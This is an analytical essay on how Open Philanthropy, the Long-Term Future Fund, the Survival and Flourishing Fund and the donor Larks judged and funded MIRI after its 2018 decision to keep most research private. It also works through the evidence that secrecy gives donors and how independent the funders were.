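Open Philanthropy chose the size of the grant partly to send a message. It thought one could defend any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and it chose the one it felt would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI", knowing that other donors would be watching.

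Open Philanthropy also said that it would probably renew the grant after a year, but was likely to reassess MIRI in more depth after two. To keep its funding then, MIRI would probably have to offer a stronger and more easily checked case for its research, impressive results from its newer machine-learning agenda, or some other new benefit. The two years ended in the autumn of 2018, when MIRI announced that it would keep most results private.

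### A ten percent chance

In 2017, before the next grant, Dewey published his own assessment of the part of agent foundations that MIRI called highly reliable agent design. In this work, MIRI was trying to describe completely, and from first principles, how an agent should reason and make decisions. Dewey warned that colleagues and advisers disagreed with some of what he wrote, and that parts of it were very likely wrong.

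He had trouble getting a clear argument for the research from his many conversations with MIRI, so he reconstructed one. It starts from the premises that advanced AI will have a huge impact and that past some point people may be unable to intervene. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic, so designers need that account first.

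Soares mostly accepted this summary but wanted to be clearer about the mistakes. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. This looked like a small choice, but it was still causing security holes decades later. He did not think an AGI's code had to be free of bugs, and he expected that most seriously flawed designs would simply not work.

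Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, but he mainly doubted whether a better one would apply to real machines. He could find no case where a complete theory of this kind had helped someone fix or design an AI system. The nearest example was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that no computer could run. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him it inspired them, but he thought MIRI was promising more than inspiration.

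He was also bothered that so few AI researchers, even among those he considered very thoughtful about AI risk, had become advocates of the work. He could see how that evidence might mislead, because professional philosophers had also shown little interest in MIRI's decision theory, which he was fairly sure was a significant step forward in philosophy. But a few philosophers who had studied the theory seriously had persuaded him of its value, and he knew of no similar experts on the AI side.

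Dewey gave a chance of about 20 percent that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming that researchers did relatively little other alignment work. He then halved it, because he thought other work might make the theory unnecessary. Developers might, for example, train AI systems to reason as people do, using human examples and feedback. Dewey borrowed an argument from Christiano that such a system would need only a rough idea of what people want. That would be enough for it to see that the user would not approve of being killed, and it could ask about the rest.

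So he settled on around 10 percent. The figure would have been lower without the optimism of MIRI's researchers, whom he considered thoughtful and who had a good record of thinking about AI risk. He thought it would be a mistake to give their views only a very small chance, such as 1 percent, of being closer to the truth than his.

A grant can make sense at those odds, because the funder also has to consider what would happen without its money. If a popular line of research has a 50 percent chance of proving useful, but there is a 90 percent chance that someone else would pay for it anyway, a grant makes the difference in 5 percent of cases. The figure is also 5 percent for an unpopular line with a 10 percent chance of proving useful and a 50 percent chance of finding another funder. If the two cost the same and would do equal good, the funder has no reason to prefer one over the other. These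 numbers are invented, but Dewey's reasoning had the same form. He thought other funders and researchers were much more likely to neglect MIRI's work than other alignment research, and that MIRI could use money immediately, which was not generally true in AI safety.

However, he expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's safety grants to come from bringing more researchers into the field, and MIRI's theoretical work had attracted few. He was excited to support some of this research but ambivalent about funding more of it, and MIRI's size at the time seemed about right to him.

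Dewey used "some" to mean enough to keep gathering evidence about whether the theory applied to advanced AI, to let other researchers find it and perhaps take it up, and to make it reasonably likely that people would notice if he had underrated it. Secrecy makes all of this harder, because people don't advocate research they have never seen, and private results are evidence only to those allowed to see them. One can still defend a private project as a long shot, but it is a worse bet than the one Dewey described because MIRI more or less has to succeed by itself. His 10 percent estimate was also for agent foundations, whereas MIRI's largest effort after 2018 was separate research it had begun in 2017. The later grant pages contain no estimate of that work's chances of success.

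### One good review

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy raised its support to $1.25 million a year for three years. It said it had acted sooner than expected largely because of a "very positive review" of logical induction, which MIRI had by then published. The reviewer, whom Open Philanthropy did not name, was a machine-learning researcher with an interest in AI safety and an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had never found anyone with comparable credentials who was so excited about MIRI's technical work.

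Open Philanthropy gave one opinion a lot of weight. It said it would not generally make such a grant to any lab on that basis alone, and that its advisers' views, on balance, still left it sceptical. But it was now much more confident that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable. It had also made several more grants in AI safety since 2016, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

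Publication clearly mattered. Dewey and Christiano had seen logical induction in private in 2016, but Open Philanthropy said it would remain substantially uncertain about the result until MIRI wrote it up. Once the paper existed, a respected outsider could read it, and their opinion helped to more than double MIRI's annual support. This also weakens MIRI's warning that reviewers would be unimpressed whatever it did, since a stronger paper did impress someone. Meanwhile, the machine-learning agenda, which Open Philanthropy had thought it might like better, had mostly lapsed.

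Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), Open Philanthropy usually preferred not to cover more than half of a grantee's budget, so that funders would coordinate and grantees would stay independent.

### How the committee voted

By the time of the next grant, in February 2019, Open Philanthropy no longer relied on a single program officer for these decisions. It had set up a small committee to decide how much to give several of its largest grantees in effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the members as staff and "trusted outside advisors" who knew the organisations concerned, but does not name them.

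The members read material that the organisations submitted and met to discuss it, including how much more money each organisation could use. Each member then proposed how to divide a fixed budget among the grantees, with the option of saving some for later. Each grant was the average of the amounts the members proposed.

Suppose five members would give an organisation nothing, $1 million, $2 million, $3 million and $9 million. The average is $3 million, although a majority would have given no more than $2 million. A single enthusiast can therefore have a large effect: if the keenest member had asked for $4 million, the grant would have been $2 million. Open Philanthropy partly intended this. It said it had avoided majority and consensus decisions to leave room for individual judgement, in keeping with its "hits-based" approach, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large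 successes.

This method makes it hard for a donor to learn much from the size of a grant. A $3 million grant might mean that every committee member mildly approved, or that one was very excited and the rest had doubts. Open Philanthropy published the total for MIRI but not the members' votes.

Open Philanthropy said it had tried using a committee because it found it hard to settle on the right size for these grants and felt it was not providing as much oversight and vetting as it would ideally like. It added that individual donors sometimes seemed to think its investigations had been deeper than they were. Anyone who gave to MIRI because of Open Philanthropy's support should have considered that caveat first.

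### The grants made under secrecy

The committee's first round gave MIRI $2,112,500 over two years, as MIRI reported at the time. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) lists $2,652,500, because Open Philanthropy added $540,000 that November. Good Ventures, the foundation that has supplied most of the money for Open Philanthropy's grants, lists the same larger total in its own *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019).

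A much bigger grant followed in February 2020. Open Philanthropy lists it at $7,703,750, while Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) lists it at $6,243,750. MIRI (2020) explained in April that the other $1,460,000 came through a new partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later decided not to go ahead with the partnership, but other funders covered Delo's share, so MIRI received the same amount. Good Ventures seems to have listed only its own contribution.

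MIRI's figure of $4.38 million for 2020 also fits. The new two-year grant and the remaining half of the original 2019 grant ($1,056,250) add up to $8,760,000, or exactly $4.38 million a year. The table shows how the payments would have fallen, assuming that MIRI received the $540,000 addition in 2019, since MIRI counted only half of the original grant towards 2020.

| Year | From the 2017 grant | From the 2019 grant | From the 2020 grant | Total |
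|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1.25M | – | – | $1.25M |
| 2019 | $1.25M | $1.60M | – | $2.85M |
| 2020 | – | $1.06M | $3.32M | $4.38M |
| 2021 | – | – | $4.38M | $4.38M |

These totals exclude a $150,000 grant for a programme to retrain people in AI safety and $100,000 that Open Philanthropy passed through MIRI to AI Impacts, a separate project on strategic questions about AI.

Open Philanthropy's annual support rose to three and a half times its 2018 level while most of the research was private. Much of the increase followed MIRI's growth. MIRI spent about $1.9 million in 2017 and just over $7.4 million in 2020, so a funder covering half of its budget would have had to give far more. But MIRI calculated that the new money would cover roughly 60 percent of its 2020 and 2021 budgets, which was above Open Philanthropy's usual preferred limit.

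### Judging research nobody had published

Open Philanthropy's public explanation for both grants was brief. In 2019 it wrote that it saw the "basic pros and cons" much as it had in past write-ups, and that the committee's combined judgements had set the amount. It used the same sentence in 2020, and also when it announced $4,146,795 for the Centre for Effective Altruism. The wording was standard, so donors could learn nothing about MIRI from it.

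The earlier write-ups of MIRI dated from 2016 and 2017, when it still published most of its results. Neither of the later grant pages mentions the nondisclosure policy or includes the thorough reassessment that Open Philanthropy had planned for 2018. The committee may have discussed all of this at length and seen no need to write it down.

Open Philanthropy did not say whether any member had read MIRI's private research, either on the committee's page or on the two grant pages, and no other public account settles the question. Members could have read some, since Dewey and Christiano had seen logical induction in confidence and MIRI may have included private results in the material it submitted. But other donors could not tell whether members voted based on knowledge of the research or only on a good opinion of the researchers.

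The committee had advantages over the earlier method. Several people were less likely than one program officer to give MIRI too much or too little because of a personal quirk, and a fixed budget forced them to compare MIRI with other organisations. They could also consider things that a paper review misses, such as whether MIRI was well run. The paper review had also not been very reliable. Reviewers had been lukewarm about the work that led to logical induction, but within about a year Open Philanthropy was paying MIRI much more because of logical induction.

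One argument against trying too hard to evaluate this kind of research is that a young field makes faster progress when researchers feel secure and don't have to shape their work around what others can evaluate. MIRI board member Anna Salamon made this argument in the 2016 discussion of that donor's reasons. She thought more projects might fail, but the rare successes would be more valuable. The donor agreed with much of this. He added that trying to explain an idea clearly also helps the researcher, because people often discover that they don't understand it as well as they thought.

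Averaging members' guesses cancels unrelated errors but not errors they all share, which is a particular problem for secret work. Members who had read the same documents from MIRI and trusted the same few researchers could easily all be too optimistic. Open Philanthropy itself called them "a small set of close-in people". In 2016 the outside professors had been a check on such optimism, since most of them had no particular reason to think well of MIRI.

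Other donors lost more than Open Philanthropy did. In 2016 they could read the reviews, see who had made the decision, disagree with the reasons, and find out what MIRI would have to do to keep its grant. In 2020 they could see only the size of the grant, which was fifteen times as large as in 2016. In December 2019, about two months before the award, MIRI had said publicly that it was making steady progress on the 2017 research but was disappointed with the concrete results so far. Even so, it was natural to take the larger grant as a sign that the research was going well.

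A year later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) announced the $4.38 million grant and reported that most of that research had failed. Because the grant was for general support, MIRI could spend the money on whatever it tried next. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter, partly because it already had so much support and partly because it wanted firmer plans before asking donors for more.

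Open Philanthropy closed the committee in February 2022 and gave the committee's work to two of its teams. By MIRI's figures, the 2020 grant covered its share of the budget only through 2021. It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy gave MIRI general support again after that.

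## The Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Two smaller funders that distribute donors' money also supported MIRI after it stopped publishing most results. A small group of managers chooses the Long-Term Future Fund's grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for a few very wealthy donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Between when MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy and the end of 2020, the two funds gave it about $1.1 million, roughly a tenth of what Open Philanthropy awarded it in that time. But one manager of the Long-Term Future Fund explained his reasons in far more detail than Open Philanthropy did.

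### Habryka's case for MIRI

In March 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave MIRI $50,000, out of a round totaling $875,150. Oliver Habryka, who also worked on LessWrong, explained the grant in the fund's *April 2019* (2019). The fund's managers chose grants through a mixture of independent votes and discussion, and the manager most excited about a grant usually wrote the explanation, so the others may have had different reasons. Habryka said that there were more publicly defensible arguments for some of his grants, but that he had tried to give the ones that actually moved him.

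He thought MIRI was trying to create a basic theory of intelligent agents that would make sense of many powerful phenomena, as people like Turing and Shannon had done in their fields. He found it plausible that nobody could build a safe AGI without such a theory.

Only one of his reasons was about research results. Logical induction had surprised him, because he had long been pessimistic about whether MIRI's methods could make progress even in principle. He took it as some evidence that they could, though he was unsure how useful the result was or how fast MIRI was moving. MIRI had published it in 2016, before the private programme began, so he couldn't use it to judge how that programme was going.

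Habryka also gave MIRI credit for projects that taught people to reason carefully, including LessWrong, Yudkowsky's essays and Harry Potter fan fiction, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops. He considered them some of the main reasons that a community of people working on existential risk exists. That may well be true, but teaching and recruiting take different skills from finding new foundations for AI. MIRI had also just told its supporters that it was leaving outreach to others, so a donor in 2019 would mostly be funding other work.

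Habryka judged the staff to be exceptionally competent. MIRI's programmers included very early employees of several good start-ups, as well as Edward Kmett, a core developer of Haskell, the language MIRI used for much of its private code. Habryka also rated the operations team as the best he had dealt with. Good hires are better evidence about secret research than old papers, because an engineer who joins gets to see at least some of the research and can leave if it looks hopeless. But this evidence takes time to appear, and MIRI had begun its push to hire engineers only in 2017.

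His other two reasons were the integrity of MIRI's core staff and the support of other funders he trusted.

### From integrity to trust

Habryka wrote that, until recently, people who worked on alignment could not also expect funding, status and a stable social life. MIRI's core staff did the work anyway, which he took as a strong sign of integrity. He therefore expected them to decide well even when the best action was not the one that brought immediate rewards. He concluded that even "if I can't understand why their weird action is good", it would often still be correct. This gave him a reason to fund MIRI's projects when he had no view about why they were good.

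Habryka did not mention the nondisclosure policy anywhere in his explanation, but this argument covers both the policy and the research it kept private.

The early history shows that MIRI's founders weren't in it for money or prestige. It is also some evidence of good judgement, since they picked a problem that many able people later came to take seriously. It is weaker evidence for the quality of a particular research project. Incentives can cause bad decisions, but research usually fails for other reasons, such as a flawed theory or a problem that is too hard. Many people have made great personal sacrifices to spend decades on unfashionable ideas, and most of those ideas were wrong.

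The evidence was also getting old. By 2019, as Habryka noted, people could work on alignment and have a normal career. MIRI could pay its staff from multimillion-dollar grants, and a new engineer's decision to join was weaker evidence of integrity than Yudkowsky's decision in 2000 had been. MIRI's incentives had changed too, because an organisation with good funding and no obligation to show results is under little pressure to abandon a failing project.

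Integrity is much better evidence on the narrower question of whether MIRI would tell its funders if the research went badly. Habryka's argument implies that it would, and in December 2020 MIRI's leaders publicly gave up on the project they had been most excited about. So he seems to have been right about their candour, but a donor who also took their integrity as a sign that the research would work would have been disappointed.

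### Why the grant was small

The $50,000 grant to MIRI was less than 2 percent of the $2.7 million in new grants that MIRI announced on 1 April 2019. Most of that came from Open Philanthropy, and $600,000 came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports work on threats to humanity's survival.

Habryka called MIRI one of the most competent teams trying to improve the long-term future and said he had a lot of trust in its decisions. He recommended only $50,000 because MIRI's finances were solid and he thought extra money would do less good there than elsewhere. He wrote that he would be thinking very differently if he had tens of millions of dollars a year to give away.

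CFAR received $150,000 in the same round, although Habryka had more doubts about it. All of its founding staff had left, and he wasn't sure it could keep having the same impact. But it had skipped its usual fundraiser after mishandling a community dispute, and without a grant it might have had to lay off many of its staff. The amounts therefore reflected each group's need for money at least as much as Habryka's opinion of its quality.

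Habryka wasn't sure that this was the right way to divide the money. Funders in effective altruism usually stopped once a group had covered its most urgent needs, assuming that further money would achieve less and less. He suspected that a few projects do far more good than all the rest, for reasons that mostly stay constant over a project's life, such as an organisation's philosophy, core staff and choice of problem. If so, a funder should keep giving to its best guess at such a project well after its urgent needs are met.

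This reasoning suits a secretive organisation quite well, because donors can learn about its staff and philosophy without reading its results. But secrecy strengthens two of Habryka's objections to it. He said the argument only works if funders can tell which projects are exceptional, and he found it hard to put limits on his own uncertainty about that. He also said that funders who are this unsure should support many different groups for a while and see how they do. Funders learn much less from this if a group doesn't show its results.

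He also worried that too much money can harm an organisation by tempting it to hire too fast or attracting people with bad motives. He said he was confused about the value of giving MIRI more, and planned to think about it again before the next round.

### The grants of November 2018 and April 2020

The Long-Term Future Fund had already given MIRI $40,000 on 30 November 2018, eight days after MIRI announced its policy. The managers explained the grant in three sentences in the fund's *November 2018* (2018). They said that MIRI wanted money for the research directions in its recent update, that this was one promising approach to alignment, and that MIRI believed it could use more funding productively. They didn't comment on the update's announcement that most results would stay private, perhaps because they had run a very short application process to finish before the end-of-year giving season.

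The Long-Term Future Fund gave MIRI $100,000 in April 2020. In the fund's *April 2020* (2020), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had joined the fund's managers, called MIRI "a challenging organization to evaluate", partly because it had decided to keep much of its research private. She added that its public work didn't fit neatly into an existing discipline, and that the case for that work depended on guesses about how AI research would develop.

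She still thought there was enough evidence that MIRI was doing good work. She cited the team's track record, the quality of some recent hires and, most notably, the acceptance of one of MIRI's decision theory papers by *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal in the field. This was real progress since 2016, when MIRI had conceded that no leading decision theorist publicly endorsed its work. The journal's reviewers had read the paper and had no obvious reason to favour MIRI. But they were judging it as philosophy, and it belonged to MIRI's older, public line of research. Their approval showed that MIRI's staff could do high-quality work, which is only indirect evidence about a separate effort to replace gradient descent.

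In the same round, Matt Wage, a fellow manager, recommended $68,200 for Rethink Priorities, a research group that frequently publishes its findings. He expected this openness to make it pretty clear whether the group was doing good research, so that both the group and its supporters would learn sooner whether to stop. The fund gave MIRI a larger sum for private research, which didn't offer the fund's donors that safeguard.

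Like MIRI, the researcher Tushant Jha had little public work to show. Habryka recommended $40,000 for Jha, mostly because Jha had strong references and had impressed him in a few conversations. In the same round, the fund gave Will Bradshaw $25,000 to study how people should make decisions about infohazards. Habryka thought relatively little public work existed on the subject, so MIRI and its funders had few established standards for judging when secrecy was justified.

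The Long-Term Future Fund made four grants to MIRI between 2018 and 2020, totaling $678,994. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists the same total for the fund, so the fund apparently gave MIRI nothing in 2021.

### Other funders as evidence

Habryka's last reason was that many people he trusted already supported MIRI. He named Open Philanthropy, BERI, the Future of Life Institute (a charity concerned with AI and other large risks) and Jaan Tallinn, and noted that the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom advised MIRI. He also named two backers, Peter Thiel and Vitalik Buterin, whose perspectives he valued though he did not necessarily trust them directly.

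This can be good evidence. A busy grantmaker can't investigate everything, and several careful people who reach the same conclusion separately are less likely to be wrong than one. The strength of the evidence depends on whether their judgments were independent.

Suppose a donor thinks a research project is as likely to be good as bad, which is odds of 1 to 1. A funder that judges for itself supports 60 percent of good projects and 20 percent of bad ones. Its support is three times as likely if the project is good, so that support triples the odds to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. If a second funder investigates independently and also supports the project, the odds triple again to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. But if the second funder copies the first, it would have given its support whether the project was good or bad, so the donor should stay at 75 percent.

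Partial copying also makes the second funder's support much weaker evidence that a project is good. If the second funder copies the first funder half the time and judges for itself the other half, it will support 80 percent of the good projects the first funder backed and 60 percent of the bad ones. Its support then raises the odds that a project is good only from 3:1 to 4:1, or 80 percent.

MIRI's funders were far from independent of one another. Before Habryka's time, the Long-Term Future Fund had a single manager, Nick Beckstead, who also worked at Open Philanthropy. In August 2018 he recommended a grant of $488,994, which makes up most of the fund's total support for MIRI. *July 2018* (Beckstead, 2018) refers readers to Open Philanthropy's write-ups for his opinions of the organisations he was funding, so the grant did not represent a second opinion independent of Open Philanthropy's.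 He set the amounts roughly in proportion to each group's staff, but gave MIRI somewhat more because donors had shown more interest in the Long-Term Future Fund than in the other fund he managed.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn's donations paid for BERI's programme of grants to organisations. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records a gift from him of about $5 million in December 2017. Andrew Critch, one of BERI's founders, had been a research fellow at MIRI, though BERI's staff may have formed their own view of it.

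Some of the grantmakers also owed their interest in the field partly to Yudkowsky. In the same 2019 round, Habryka recommended giving copies of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story to winners of mathematics olympiads. He wrote that a substantial number of the community's top people, including some of the fund's managers, had joined because of it. The fund relied on MIRI's judgement as well. Another manager, Alex Zhu, recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers doing deconfusion work, and said that MIRI's researchers would assess its quality.

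The funders' support is still some evidence in MIRI's favour, because people who know an organisation well often have better information than strangers, and most of these funders had followed MIRI for years. But six respected names on a list of funders are closer to two or three independent opinions.

What the funders had seen matters even more for the secret research. A funder who knew nothing about it would have supported MIRI equally whether it was going well or badly, so that support is no evidence either way. Habryka didn't say whether any of the supporters he named had seen private work. Open Philanthropy's staff had, but the documented case was logical induction in 2016, before the new programme existed. Buterin's large gift came in 2017, before the nondisclosure policy. Russell and Bostrom may have learned more as advisers, but Habryka mentioned only that they advised MIRI.

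Habryka was more careful about this when he recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, the doctoral student who had worried about duplicating MIRI's unpublished insights. He doubted that Turner's research on limiting an AI system's effects would address the core problems of alignment. He recommended the grant because researchers he trusted had told him they were excited about the work, and he said he probably would not have done so otherwise. Turner's work was public, so these researchers could read it and disagree with Habryka about its merits, but he cited no such readers for MIRI's private research.

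### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund sets its grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI's grants programme, money that originally came from Tallinn. Critch set up the fund with Tallinn's support and helped design its method, the S-Process (the S stands for simulation).

A handful of volunteers, called recommenders, examine the applications in each round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) explains that each recommender estimates how much good an extra dollar would do for each applicant, depending on how much that applicant has already received. The recommenders then discuss and revise their estimates. Tallinn and the other funders state, in a similar way, how much they value following each recommender's judgement. A spreadsheet uses these numbers to simulate many ways of delegating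 the decision, and the funders can make final adjustments to the result.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how estimates can turn into grants. One recommender has $300,000 to divide between MIRI and another group, in blocks of $100,000. She rates MIRI's first three blocks at 10, 6 and 2, and the other group's at 8, 5 and 1. She funds the three highest-rated blocks, at 10, 8 and 6. Two of these are MIRI's, so MIRI gets $200,000. A second recommender with the same budget thinks MIRI is useless and gives it nothing, but MIRI still gets $200,000 because he can withhold only his own share.

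According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, its process is designed to generally favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them like. The fund warned readers not to treat the results as the group's average opinion. Open Philanthropy's committee also left room for grants backed by a single enthusiast, so either funder could have made its grants even if most of the people involved had serious doubts.

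### The awards to MIRI

The Survival and Flourishing Fund ran two grant rounds in 2019, neither of which funded MIRI itself. The fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) lists $100,000 with MIRI as the receiving charity, but the money was for AI Impacts. The lack of a grant is poor evidence of disapproval, since BERI had given MIRI $600,000 that spring.

BERI was handing over its grantmaking at this time. MIRI had expected another $600,000 from it in early 2020 and received $300,000.

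The new fund's support for MIRI came in its two 2020 rounds. Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, also contributed to the first round. The table compares the fund's lists with the amounts MIRI reported.

| Round | Fund's own money | Tallinn | McCaleb | Total listed | Reported by MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2020 | $20,000 | $280,000 | $40,000 | $340,000 | $340,000 |
| Second half of 2020 | – | $543,000 | – | $543,000 | $563,000 |
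| Whole year | $20,000 | $823,000 | $40,000 | $883,000 | $903,000 |

In December 2020, MIRI (2020) announced $563,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund "on top of support they provided earlier this year", and separately put the fund's total support for 2020 at $903,000. That total consists of the $563,000 and the $340,000 that MIRI's *May 2020 Newsletter* (2020) had reported.

The two accounts of the second round still differ by $20,000. There is an identical gap for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, which announced $799,000 from that round (CHAI, 2020), while the fund listed $779,000. The same adjustment after the recommendations probably explains both gaps, but neither MIRI nor CHAI mentioned one.

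Tallinn personally supplied more than 90 percent of the money listed for MIRI. MIRI received the second-largest total in each round, after LessWrong in the first and CHAI in the second. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's full list of grants shows no award for MIRI itself in 2021, but it does show another $303,000 for AI Impacts, received through MIRI. That year Tallinn also gave about $2.1 million to the Long-Term Future Fund through this process, making him a major donor to another of MIRI's funders.

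### What the Survival and Flourishing Fund explained

The Survival and Flourishing Fund published its method and its totals but no reasons for individual grants. For MIRI, it listed the amount, the source and the words "General support". Recommenders could publish their own estimates if they protected their colleagues' anonymity and applicants' privacy, so a donor might have learned more by asking one of them. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* announced a page explaining his giving policies and a commitment for 2020–2024. One reader replied that a worked example of the S-Process would help people comment on it.

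Donors couldn't always tell whose judgement they were relying on. Six people served as recommenders in each of the 2020 rounds. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020), four in the first round agreed to be named: Critch, McCaleb, Habryka and Zhu. In the second round, only Habryka and Eric Rogstad, a software engineer, gave their names. Habryka and Zhu had both recommended grants for the Long-Term Future Fund in 2019, and McCaleb was also one of the funders. Critch's time at MIRI may have helped him judge its research, but it also made him less independent.

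In the second round, any recommender could veto a grant's inclusion on the published list, though the funders could still make the grant privately. MIRI's $543,000 stayed on the list, so none of the six recommenders objected strongly enough to use the veto. We can't infer the same about the $340,000 from the first round, because the recommenders in that round had voted unanimously to give up their vetoes.

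MIRI announced the second award in the same post that reported its main private project had largely failed. The fund's announcement doesn't show whether the recommenders already knew this from MIRI's application or still thought the project was viable when they made their estimates. If they knew, they were supporting MIRI's researchers in the hope that they would find something better.

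## Larks, the reviewer who stopped donating

Open Philanthropy and the other grantmakers could meet MIRI's researchers and ask for material in confidence, but most donors could not. They could turn to Larks, the pen name of a donor who reviewed AI safety organisations every year from 2016 to 2021. He had given to MIRI for many years, but he stopped in December 2018, a month after MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy, and did not resume in any of his next three reviews.

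Larks had friendly ties to MIRI. He had been a summer fellow there when it was still the Singularity Institute, and had friends on its staff. He showed MIRI a draft of what he had written about it and thanked its staff for being very generous with their time in trying to help him understand their work.

### Output against budget

Larks, who had a background in investment, compared his job to a securities analyst's. He read the research each organisation had produced during the year, summarised the pieces he thought mattered, and weighed them against what the organisation had spent. He also estimated its runway, or how long its cash and promised grants would last at its planned budget, because a group with several years' money could wait for more.

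Larks focused on papers and mostly left out public outreach, because papers are easier to measure and he thought progress would come from persuading AI researchers, mainly through good technical work. He used no formula, and wrote that he had "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science". He did not generally check the proofs in the papers he read.

The approach still let him settle some comparisons. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk both wrote mainly about strategy and covered several kinds of catastrophe. In 2018 Larks gave to GCRI because its budget was much smaller and he wasn't sure it had produced less than the Cambridge group.

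MIRI had done well by this method while it was publishing. Before the policy, Larks called its work a "long-shot bet" on a particular view of the strategic landscape, but thought that anyone who accepted the bet would find MIRI "basically irreplaceable". He expected companies to solve some safety problems without donors' help, since they can't sell self-driving cars that keep crashing, but he didn't expect them to do MIRI's kind of mathematics.

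He published his donation decisions in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet and that anyone can decode in seconds. He wanted readers to reach their own conclusions before they saw his, and the cipher was an easy way to stop donors from copying one another.

Larks also thought that a new organisation, which has no record, should get its money from people who know it well. As it matures and produces work that strangers can check, it can raise money from a larger and less expert group, much as a start-up eventually sells shares to the public. MIRI was eighteen years old in 2018 and was moving in the other direction. It resembled a listed company going private, except that such a company buys out its outside shareholders and MIRI still wanted outsiders' money.

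### A year with almost nothing to read

Larks judged that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" in 2018, with a few exceptions. He liked *Embedded Agency*, but thought it contained little new for someone who had worked through MIRI's earlier, harder papers. The exceptions also included an illustrated explanation of some results about logical induction, a dialogue comparing alignment to rocket science, and a written debate with Paul Christiano about his plan for safe AI. Most of this explained or defended ideas MIRI already had.

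The new policy can't have caused all of this, because MIRI announced it only in late November. But MIRI had been moving its effort into private work since 2017. Larks had understood that the secret research would mostly supplement the existing programmes, but he now learned that nearly all of them would become secret.

His method assumed that one year's papers were a fair sample of what an organisation could do, and he said he hoped output did not vary too much from year to year. By his later figures, MIRI spent $3.75 million in 2018. If he gave no credit for its private research, MIRI would look like terrible value for money, but if he gave credit he would have to guess how much, and the comparison with other groups would depend mostly on that guess.

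Larks also thought secret research was worth less even if it succeeded. In his view, interesting problems attracted new people to the field, and solving some of them attracted more by giving the field credibility. A secret solution might still help someone build a safe AI, but it would not attract anyone. He worried that if MIRI hid its best work, the field would look unproductive to the people it needed.

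### Paying for secrets

Larks accepted much of MIRI's argument for secrecy. He thought AI safety involved enough infohazards that secrecy might be necessary, and that without it researchers might sensibly avoid risky topics. He couldn't name anyone much better suited than MIRI to do secret research if preventing a catastrophe required it.

He still had to decide whether to pay for it, and he saw a danger either way. If donors give money to anyone who says "trust me, it's very important and has to be secret", charlatans will learn to say it, but refusing rewards researchers for revealing dangerous ideas in exchange for funding. Larks even wondered whether it was wise to publicise that somebody was doing secret research.

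Larks's refusal to donate probably carried little risk of pushing MIRI into publishing something harmful. MIRI had already said that it expected more trouble raising money and would accept this, and Open Philanthropy was about to give it much more than before. A poorer group that depended on small donors would have felt more pressure to publish, and so would MIRI if its large funders had adopted Larks's rule.

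To explain why he couldn't simply take MIRI's word, Larks listed three other reasons a group might have for not publishing:

- It has failed to produce anything publishable.
- Its members enjoy fooling themselves into thinking they have exciting secrets.
- It is doing something bad and does not want to get caught.

He did not accuse MIRI of any of these. A year later he added that its researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested they at least believed their work was important. But he said history has many examples of talented, reclusive teams that spent years on something pointless.

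Self-deception is the hardest of the three to rule out. A fraud has to lie, and a failed researcher at least knows there is nothing to show. People who have fooled themselves will seem sincere when they tell a donor that the work is going well, because they believe it.

### What silence says about a group

An example with invented numbers shows how much a donor can learn when a research group publishes nothing. Suppose 50 of 100 groups are productive, and in a given year 80 percent of the productive groups publish something, as do 20 percent of the unproductive ones. Then 10 productive groups and 40 unproductive ones publish nothing. A donor who initially thought a group was 50 percent likely to be productive should lower that to 20 percent after a year without publications, because only 10 of the 50 groups that published nothing are productive.

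Now suppose all 100 groups have a policy of not publishing. Half are productive, but the policy keeps all of them silent. A group's silence is therefore no evidence against it, and the donor should still think it 50 percent likely to be productive.

But groups choose their policies. Suppose that unproductive groups are three times as likely to choose this one, perhaps because it spares them embarrassment, so that 30 unproductive groups adopt it and only 10 productive ones do. A donor who learns that a group has adopted the policy should then lower their estimate of the chance that it is productive to 25 percent, which is almost as bad as unexplained silence.

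| What the donor learns | Productive groups | Unproductive groups | Chance that the group is productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| It published nothing and has no policy | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| It follows a policy that every group follows | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| It chose a policy that unproductive groups favour three to one | 10 | 30 | 25% |

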